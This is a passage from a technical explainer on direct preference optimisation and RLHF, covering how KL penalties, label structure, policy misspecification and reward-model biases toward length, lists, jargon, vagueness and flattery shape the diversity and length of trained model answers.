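$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL penalty has two parts. An entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, and a cross-entropy term penalises it for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model. Beta scales both terms, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

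Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own coefficient, $\alpha$, and has the optimum

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves a 60/40 preference at 60/40 when the reference model gives both answers equal probability, however small beta is. But if beta is 0.1, this setting also raises the reference model's probabilities to the power of 0.1, so an answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model starts out only four times less likely. Excluding nonsense then depends almost entirely on the reward. Slocum and colleagues found that a setting between ordinary DPO and full proportionality worked best, and that quality fell when they set $\alpha$ too high.

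Another option is to replace the reverse KL, the standard penalty, with a different divergence. The reverse KL averages the log-ratio over the policy's answers, while the forward KL averages it over the reference model's. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL that could remedy lost diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the strength of the penalty and the gaps between rewards matter more, and that the forward KL can also produce a concentrated optimum.

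Their formula for the forward version, applied to the 60/40 example, partly supports each side. With beta at 0.1, the less popular answer keeps 11% of the probability, compared with under 2% for the reverse KL. With beta at 0.01, it keeps only about 1%, so little variety remains, but still far more than the reverse KL would leave.

Losing variety isn't always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half the population believes a misconception, a model should not assert it in half its answers. Disagreement can also be noise. Slocum and colleagues report that annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the Helpful and Harmless data, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random error. In that case, amplifying the majority filters out mistakes, as a vote would. But the optimal policy filters out minority tastes in the same way, because mistakes and tastes both appear in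 the data only as percentages.

The optimum also doesn't explain every collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Equal rewards should have left the ratio between the two numbers unchanged, but all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred, and the others settled on 2, which is less likely at the optimum. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so it may reinforce whichever answer happens to come up more often early in training. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such feedback loop. The experiment is small, but it gives some support to the old suspicion that reinforcement learning itself contributes to collapse.

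The formula also assumes a KL penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that reinforcement learning without one has no such target, although sampling from the policy still favours solutions close to the starting model.

### Unanimous labels

If everyone prefers one answer to another, no finite reward gap fits that preference, which breaks the Bradley-Terry condition. Dividing an infinite gap by beta leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, whether beta is 0.01 or 100.

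Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It matters in practice because most preference datasets have one label per pair, so even a pair that would split annotators six to four looks unanimous.

With such a label, the DPO loss never reaches a minimum. A wider margin between the two implicit rewards always lowers it slightly, from about 0.007 at a margin of 5 to about 0.00005 at 10. A larger beta still limits how far a short training run can move the model, because the gradient fades as the margin grows and a larger beta reaches a given margin with a smaller move. The stopping point then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as beta, whereas the theory predicts that it depends on beta alone.

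The problem is less severe than it could be because annotators do disagree, as the Helpful and Harmless figure shows, and because a network shares its parameters across prompts. If it trains on a thousand similar pairs whose labels split 600 to 400, it may learn something close to the 60% preference even though each label is all or nothing. The problem is worst when a model trains long enough to memorise individual pairs.

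PPO has the same flaw in principle, because its reward model trains on the same labels with the same loss. In practice, the reward model usually underfits, so the gap it learns between the winner's and loser's rewards stays finite. With a gap of 3 and beta at 1, the KL penalty keeps the best policy giving the losing response about 5% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this underfitting as an accidental safeguard, which DPO loses by dropping the separate reward model.

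Their own remedy starts from a more general objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the competing answers and $\Psi$ is any increasing function. Setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds gives RLHF and DPO. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. If the reference model and $\mu$ each produce two answers equally often, and everyone prefers the same one, the IPO policy gives that answer 62% of the time with beta at 1 and 99.3% with beta at 0.1. The penalty therefore limits the policy again, although a small beta still produces a lopsided one.

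When labels are unanimous, the theory therefore predicts a loss of variety, worse for DPO than for PPO. Unanimous labels don't inherently favor longer or shorter answers. The policy will learn to write longer answers if the chosen ones tend to be longer, or shorter answers if they tend to be shorter, and it may overshoot in either case.

### Ties and disagreeing annotators

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "these are equally good". An annotator with no preference must still pick one answer, and DPO then trains the policy to favor it over the other. Random picks mostly cancel out over a large dataset, but if annotators break ties by choosing the answer that looks more thorough, the policy learns to write longer answers. The same prediction holds for PPO, but in both cases it depends on whether annotators break ties this way, which theory can't establish.

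Disagreement causes a different problem, because a single score per answer can't describe two groups with different tastes. Suppose that 60% of people prefer short answers and score a short, a medium and a long one at 4, 2 and 0, while the other 40% score them at 0, 2 and 4. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the population as a whole doesn't. Short beats medium 58% of the time and medium beats long 58% of the time, so a single set of scores would require short to beat long 65% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. Both DPO and a reward model therefore have to get at least one of these comparisons wrong. Which comparison is most wrong depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset, so the error has no consistent direction.

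Even when one set of scores fits perfectly, averaging over people can favour an answer that nobody likes best. Suppose half the annotators want a firm yes to a question and half want a firm no. Each group scores its own answer at 2, the opposing answer at 0 and a hedged answer at 1.5. The yes group prefers the hedge to a firm yes 38% of the time, and the no group prefers it 82% of the time. Overall, annotators prefer the hedge to either firm answer 60% of the time. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy hedges 96% of the time.

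Averaging the preferences of annotators who fall into different camps is the clearest theoretical route to blandness in the ordinary sense, as opposed to low diversity. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Siththaranjan and others that treats reward learning as a form of Borda count, a voting system that awards points for second and third places and so tends to reward broadly acceptable candidates. The averaging happens when the scores are fitted, before any reinforcement learning, so it affects DPO just as much. How often real annotators divide this way is an empirical question.

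### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The equivalence theorem assumes a fully flexible policy, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, and changing one parameter alters the probabilities of many answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) examine how this affects DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. An estimator is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data.

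Each policy the network can represent corresponds to one implicit reward function. If the true reward is not among them, DPO picks the closest one. Gopalan and colleagues prove that which one is closest depends on how often each pair of answers is compared, so two datasets that reflect identical preferences can produce different policies. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't remove this dependence.

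Their main example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, so the policy can't make both more likely than C.

Suppose the annotators only ever compare A with C. They tend to prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes B, the best answer, less likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model knows that B is best and lowers $\theta$. With beta at 10, the results are:

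| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| RLHF | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

DPO has made the policy slightly worse than it was before training. If the three possible comparisons had been equally common, DPO would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction. Shi and colleagues had already found a case in which a limited policy learns nothing from DPO, but in this case the policy gets worse.

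The proof requires a beta large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point, but developers usually choose 0.1 or less. In this example, a smaller beta increases the disagreement, and at 0.1 DPO almost always produces A while RLHF almost always produces B. The comparison favors RLHF, though, because it assumes a reward model that scores B correctly. If annotators never compared B with anything, a real reward model would have to extrapolate B's score from other comparisons.

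Reinforcement learning also has problems when the network can represent only some policies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that record only whether an answer is valid. The ideal policy would discard the invalid answers and otherwise keep the base model's probabilities. If the network can't represent that policy, a small beta pushes it towards policies it can represent that almost always give valid answers, and these tend to repeat a few safe answers. The paper predicts this effect but doesn't estimate its size.

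A limited policy can reduce variety under reinforcement learning, while under DPO it makes the outcome depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. Neither effect directly predicts the length of answers. A toy model with three answers also can't show how restrictive a network with billions of parameters is.

### What a preference pair leaves open

DPO and RLHF differ most clearly in how they treat answers that appear in no preference pair. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dataset contains only a comparison in which the first beat the second. Two very different policies fit it equally well:

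| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Third answer | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Policy 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.28 |

Both policies make the chosen answer six times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. A developer would want the first policy. The second has cut the probability of the chosen answer by 85% and nearly always gives an answer that no annotator has judged.

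This is *likelihood displacement*, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely during training and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Gopalan and colleagues credit Pal, Razin and others with showing that a single gradient step on the DPO loss can cause it. They also cite experiments by Tajwar and colleagues (2024) in which the chosen answers lost probability while their lead over the rejected ones grew.

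The equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the reward gaps between *all* the answers. For real prompts, almost every possible answer is a "third answer" that appears in no comparison.

In a related result, Song and others (2024) constructed an implicit reward that is close to the true one but belongs to a policy far from the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues object that DPO might never reach that policy. The same caution applies to the table. Two policies having the same loss doesn't mean that training is equally likely to reach them, because the outcome also depends on the network and the optimiser.

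A simple model shows how that choice could lead to longer answers. Suppose a policy has one parameter, $\theta$, that controls how strongly it favors length, and three possible answers of 100, 200 and 400 words. Their probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{2\theta}$ and $e^{4\theta}$, and all three are equally likely at the start. Annotators compare only the two shorter answers and prefer the 200-word one. DPO raises $\theta$ to make the 200-word answer more likely relative to the 100-word one, but this increases the weight of the 400-word answer even more. When $\theta$ reaches 0.5, the probability of the 200-word answer has fallen from 33% to 23%, while that of the 400-word answer has risen to 63%. To match a 60/40 preference with beta at 0.1, $\theta$ has to reach about 4, and by then the policy gives the 400-word answer more than 99.9% of the time.

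In this example, the policy learned "longer is better" from a comparison between two fairly short answers and extrapolated to 400 words, a length outside the range of the data. The effect should be weaker in a real model, which has many other ways to tell the two answers apart. If the chosen answer had been the shorter one, the same process would have favoured very short answers. Displacement can therefore exaggerate a length preference in the data, but it doesn't create one. This argument is separate from the claim that the DPO loss favours long answers because it sums log-probabilities over tokens.

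Its effect on variety is equally uncertain. The displaced probability may concentrate on one answer, as in both examples, or spread over thousands, which would make the policy more varied and possibly less coherent.

PPO scores and penalises the answers that the policy actually writes. Policy 2's penalty would therefore be more than five times Policy 1's, so Policy 2 could win only if the reward model gave the third answer a high enough score. In the length example, a reward model that had learned from other prompts that 400 words is too many would move the policy back towards shorter answers. One that had learned only that longer is better would push the policy towards longer answers, as DPO does, and PPO would find the 400-word answer by searching for high scores. Users would see the same result, but developers can watch average length and reward rise during PPO training, whereas under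 DPO the drift can go unnoticed until someone samples from the model.

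## What preference labels and judges reward

According to the theory, DPO will lengthen answers if the chosen answers in its data tend to be longer, and will make them more alike if annotators keep favouring the same kind of text. Researchers have looked for these biases in real labels and in reward models trained on them. DPO doesn't use a reward model, but reward models are still relevant because they fit the same labels with the same loss, and so show what a network can learn from them. Developers also use automatic scorers to label DPO's training pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues did with their film reviews.

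### How early reward models scored length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as a request for unhelpful output, so nobody judged them.

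| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
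| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The labels favour length only slightly. On WebGPT, someone who always picked the longer answer would agree with the annotators 55.7% of the time. The scores of the reward model trained on those labels were much more closely tied to length, with a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same prompt.

To find out where PPO's reward gains came from, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain occurred within bands, and the rest came from moving to longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the SFT model's answers were as long as the PPO model's. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, the within-band share was 15%. Stack's share was much higher, which may be partly because its SFT answers were already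 close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length. An answer scored 1 if it hit a target length $L$ and less the further it was from the target:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

For example, if the target is 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5. This reward does not measure quality, yet PPO with it beat the SFT model about as often as PPO with the learned reward did. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favour longer answers.

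But the judges' preferences did not depend on length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run produced longer answers and a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, which the reference model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, some of the extra length carried content that the judges valued.

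The same experiments help separate the effect of the labels from that of the reinforcement learning. Changes to PPO, such as tripling the KL coefficient or discarding very long answers, often limited the growth in length, but in every run that trained successfully the answers were still longer than the SFT model's. Changing the preference data could do more. The team removed pairs from the Stack data until, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one. With PPO itself unchanged, training its reward model on the balanced data shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time.

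Balancing worked less well on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy at choosing the preferred answer fell to 52.6%, almost chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length dropped only from 0.67 to 0.62, and PPO still lengthened answers. So a reward model can favour long answers even when the longer answer is not preferred more often in its training pairs.

To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair. For most pairs it stayed near zero, meaning the model barely distinguished the two answers. Where the model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it agreed with the label and when it didn't. Length is easier to learn than the other reasons for people's choices. DPO's implicit reward is learned from the same kind of labels, so it could learn the same shortcut.

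### Newer reward models do not always favour length

Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, and four newer ones that scored at or near the top of a standard benchmark. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the padded and unpadded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

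| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer over the wrong one | Picks the verbose correct answer over the wrong one | Correlation of reward with length, all prompts pooled | Correlation of reward with length, within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
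| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

DeBERTa couldn't tell right from wrong when the answers were about equally long, and it seemed to do well with the padded answers only because it preferred longer ones. The other four models did worse when the correct answer was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, so padding made it rank a correct answer below a wrong one on at least a quarter of the problems. A reader might reasonably prefer the shorter solution to a school problem, but only if it is correct. Fein and colleagues link this preference for shorter answers to the curated data that developers used to remove the preference for long ones.

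This suggests that automatic judges don't always reward length. If a developer used one of these four models to label mathematics answers for DPO, the labels could favour shorter solutions.

In the last two columns of the table, all five pooled correlations are clearly positive, but the within-prompt correlations are much weaker. The pooled correlations come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety, while the within-prompt correlations come from 64 candidate answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The different test sets explain only part of the gap. When Fein and colleagues pooled the AlpacaEval answers across prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.10 within prompts.

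A pooled correlation includes differences between prompts. If requests for essays receive both longer answers and higher scores than requests for facts, the correlation rises even if length doesn't affect how the reward model compares two essays. Such differences can't make DPO or RLHF favor longer answers, because adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The within-prompt correlation is therefore the relevant one for training. None of the five exceeds 0.17, whereas Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the prompts and answers differed, but it suggests that newer reward models depend much less on length.

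### How a judge's length bias distorts comparisons

Researchers also use language models as judges to compare finished systems, so a judge's bias affects the reported results even if the training labels were clean. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the judge's preference for length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of that model winning. It will win 62% of the comparisons, and a developer who picks training settings by win rate will pick the ones that produce longer answers. Testing may not reveal the problem if the judge has the same bias as the model that labelled the training data.

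Borisov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) in which the questions already contained their answers, so no calculation was needed. GPT-4, acting as judge, still systematically preferred long answers full of unnecessary working, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for this advantage, but Fein and colleagues point out that an adjustment learned across all prompts may be wrong for a particular prompt. They tested a similar global correction that another team had designed for reward models. It cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average magnitude of the within-prompt correlation stayed at about 0.1. After the correction, the within-prompt correlation was negative for four of the five models, up from one, meaning that longer answers to the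 same prompt now tended to receive lower scores from those four models.

A deeper difficulty with correcting for length is that longer answers often contain more information. Hu and others (2024) split a judge's win rate into *desirability*, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information in the answer, which does. They argue that the added information is the main reason longer answers win. If so, setting the length term to zero removes the credit for useful detail as well as for padding. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids the regression but doesn't establish how long the answer should have been.

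The training labels are ambiguous in the same way. An annotator who chose the longer answer may have preferred it for its length, or may have noticed that the shorter one left out a step. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length can be legitimate, since longer answers may be more informative.

Fein and colleagues removed length information from five reward models by finding the direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished verbose answers from concise ones, and subtracting it. On the mathematics problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with padded answers rose from 56% to 76%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Most of the information about quality in these models therefore seems separable from length. This may not have been true of the WebGPT reward model in 2023, which lost nearly all its accuracy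 after balancing, although balancing had also shrunk its training set.

### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Another way to separate style from substance is to rewrite answers so that only the style changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model took an answer to each of 100 questions and rewrote it to exaggerate that feature. Because rewriting can change other things too, the model then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one. Three people judged each pair of rewrites. The study compared their majority vote with the choices of four reward models, all trained on a 2024 collection called Skywork, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

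The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, about 15% of the time, because people often preferred lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise because each pair had only three votes, but random annotator errors wouldn't push it above half.

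Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. DPO can amplify these modest majorities. If two answers differed only in jargon and the reference model produced them equally often, then with a 54.4% preference and beta at 0.1, the optimal policy would produce the answer with jargon 85% of the time. The same calculation for lists gives 99.8%.

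Real pairs differ in other ways too, so their labels can teach a model to overvalue a feature that often appears alongside what annotators liked. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where little else had changed, than the training labels suggest. In the original data, technical terms probably appeared alongside expertise or detail that annotators valued, but the reward models scored jargon highly even without those qualities.

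Different labels can correct some of these habits. The team created new pairs in which the rejected answer contained the exaggerated feature, then trained the reward models on them. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, with almost no change in general accuracy. For length it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did and the new training overcorrected.

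The length comparison is harder to interpret than the others. In the paper's example of a verbose rewrite, an answer about the benefits of exercise gains a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol, so some judges may have chosen it for those facts rather than for its length. The example of vagueness is clearer because it replaces an explanation of how exercise reduces visceral fat with the claim that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

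That sentence is bland in the ordinary sense, and reward models often gave this kind of writing the higher score when people did not prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims escape criticism because they are hard to prove wrong. These results are more direct evidence about blandness than a diversity score, but they come from only 100 questions, most about natural language processing research.

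Hedging produced the opposite result. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the five reward models became about 23 percentage points less likely to rank those answers above wrong ones. In nearly every test, the models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. OpenAI's early complaint about "long hedging answers" therefore doesn't describe what these reward models encourage, at least on factual questions. This is compatible with the earlier result because a vague answer can be worded confidently.

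Labels and judges can differ on flattery, though it has less to do with length or blandness. The commercial judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Using such a judge to label DPO pairs would introduce a bias that the human labels did not have.

### A preference for familiar text

Annotators may also favour text because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and consider it a fundamental cause of lost diversity. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

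To measure the bias, they needed to hold quality constant. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. As a measure of typicality, they calculated how probable each answer was under a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training. They then modelled the reward as

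$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\epsilon$ is noise. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures the bias and would be zero if familiarity had no effect. *Verbalized Sampling* reports estimates of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both with a margin of 0.07.

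Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

As shown earlier, two answers with equal rewards keep the reference model's ratio at any beta, but typicality bias gives the more typical of two equally good answers a higher reward. Suppose the reference model produces one of two equally funny jokes twice as often as the other. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and beta at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the optimal policy produces the more common joke about 104 times as often as the other. The derivation doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it applies to DPO as well as PPO.

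The effect may be much smaller than calculated here. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the log-likelihood *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the estimate applies to the average per token, it must be divided by the answer's length before it is used in the formula. For two 20-token jokes, the exponent then drops from 6.7 to about 1.3, and the ratio grows only from 2 to about 2.4. With beta at 0.01, the ratio would reach about 14. The direction of the effect is the same either way, but its size depends heavily on answer length and beta.

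Two answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and length. Clear, well-organised writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful than confused writing. Length could contribute too, because later words are usually easier to predict, which makes a long answer more predictable on average. Part of the estimated $\alpha$ may therefore reflect qualities that annotators were right to reward.

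Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy that requires no training. Instead of asking a model for a joke about coffee, they asked for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The finished models had therefore kept much of their variety, but it didn't appear when they were asked for a single answer. The result doesn't show that typicality bias was the cause, because the same prompt might also help a model that had lost variety through a small beta or supervised fine-tuning.

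If typicality bias is real, collecting more labels won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve annotators' preference for conventional answers. It also reports that, for some models and datasets, the output is more varied than the text it is meant to match. Typicality bias makes answers more alike, but other parts of training can outweigh it.

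Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 chat answers and checked whether rewards were higher for text to which one language model assigned a higher probability than nine others did. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Labelling data with these reward models could push unrelated systems towards the same style, and sampling repeated answers from one model wouldn't detect that similarity.

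## Training runs that measure how much DPO lengthens answers

Preference labels often favour longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of how much DPO lengthens a model's answers, and found that the answers roughly doubled in length. The increases were mostly smaller in later runs on other models.

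### The first direct test

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, then trained it with DPO on two sets of human comparisons: one of Helpful and Harmless dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. They used beta values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model.

The chosen answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as either kind, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Smaller values of beta produced longer answers.

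One sample dialogue shows what the extra length can contain. A user planning to rent a moving truck asks whether anyone can drive one. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model answers "Well yes and no", suggests buying the driver's manual from Amazon, and ends with the claim that there is less plastic packaging in the world. Park and colleagues picked their examples to show standard DPO losing, so this one may not be typical.

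In a two-epoch run on the dialogues with beta at 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch, or about 130 updates at the reported batch size. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, also peaked there. Further training made the answers longer and moved the model further from the reference without improving the win rate. Park and colleagues suggest that the model learned length first, which raised the win rate because the judge favors long answers, and then failed to learn subtler preferences.

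### Can a gap of a few tokens double the length?

The formula for the optimal policy predicts a change in the model roughly as large as the one Park and colleagues observed, though they were surprised that such a small gap in the data led to it.

If preferences are fairly mild, the average gap in length between chosen and rejected answers is approximately the covariance between reward and length, which measures how strongly the two rise together. The optimal policy shifts probability towards high-reward answers, and to a first approximation this raises the average length by the same covariance divided by beta. Combining the two gives

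$$\text{increase in average length} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{average chosen length} - \text{average rejected length}}{\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1, the formula predicts an extra 39 tokens for the dialogues and 27 for the summaries. With beta at 0.05, it predicts 78 and 54, enough to at least double the average length in both datasets. With beta at 0.5, it predicts only 8 and 5.

The approximation is crude for shifts this large, and it assumes that the reference model writes answers like those in the data. It also describes the end of training, whereas the dialogue answers nearly doubled in length almost at once. Still, it shows that answers can double in length even when DPO works as intended. The formula predicts the same increase for RLHF with the same labels and beta, because both methods have the same optimal policy.

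### Does the implicit reward explain the increase?

Park and colleagues proposed a different explanation. In RLHF, the reward model has to score new answers that differ from its training data, and it may score long ones too highly. They argued that DPO's implicit reward has the same weakness, even though DPO never scores new answers during training.

To test this, they calculated the implicit reward for answers in the preference data and for answers written by the trained policy. The reward had little or no correlation with length in the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They concluded that the model had learned a bias towards length that appears only outside the training data, and that this bias drives the long answers.

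The second measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the implicit reward is calculated from the policy itself. The reward is proportional to the answer's log-ratio, which is a sum over tokens. A policy's own answers consist mostly of tokens that training has made more likely, so longer answers tend to have a larger sum. This can happen even when training has not changed their length.

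Suppose a reference model chooses each word from two equally likely options, and training changes the split to 60/40 but leaves the distribution of answer lengths the same. Each extra word still adds about 0.02, on average, to the log-ratio of the trained policy's answers. If the lengths have the same mean and standard deviation as the chosen dialogue replies, length explains about 41% of the variance in the implicit reward. That is within the range Park and colleagues reported, although this policy has no preference for length.

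The weak correlation in the training data is also ambiguous. In the same example, each extra word of reference-model text lowers the log-ratio by about 0.02. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) notes that in real training, the reference model has usually learned to imitate the chosen answers, so the average log-ratio on those answers is approximately a negative KL divergence. A policy that had learned to favor longer answers could therefore show no correlation on the training data, because this decline in the log-ratio cancels the increase from favoring length.

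However, this objection doesn't explain everything. In the two-word example, length explains more of the variance as the policy moves further from the reference model, reaching about three-quarters at a 70/30 split. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite trend when they ran a similar regression on Pythia models of three sizes. Length explained more when the policy had moved less, and also in weaker models. They suggest that a model relies on simple features such as length when its capacity is limited or it must stay close to the reference model. That fits the early increase Park and colleagues saw, but it is still a hypothesis.

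A better test would pad answers without changing their content and check whether their implicit reward rises. The correlation alone can't establish that a faulty implicit reward causes the long answers.

### Adding a penalty for length

Park and colleagues also changed the training objective to discourage long answers. They subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then becomes

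$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

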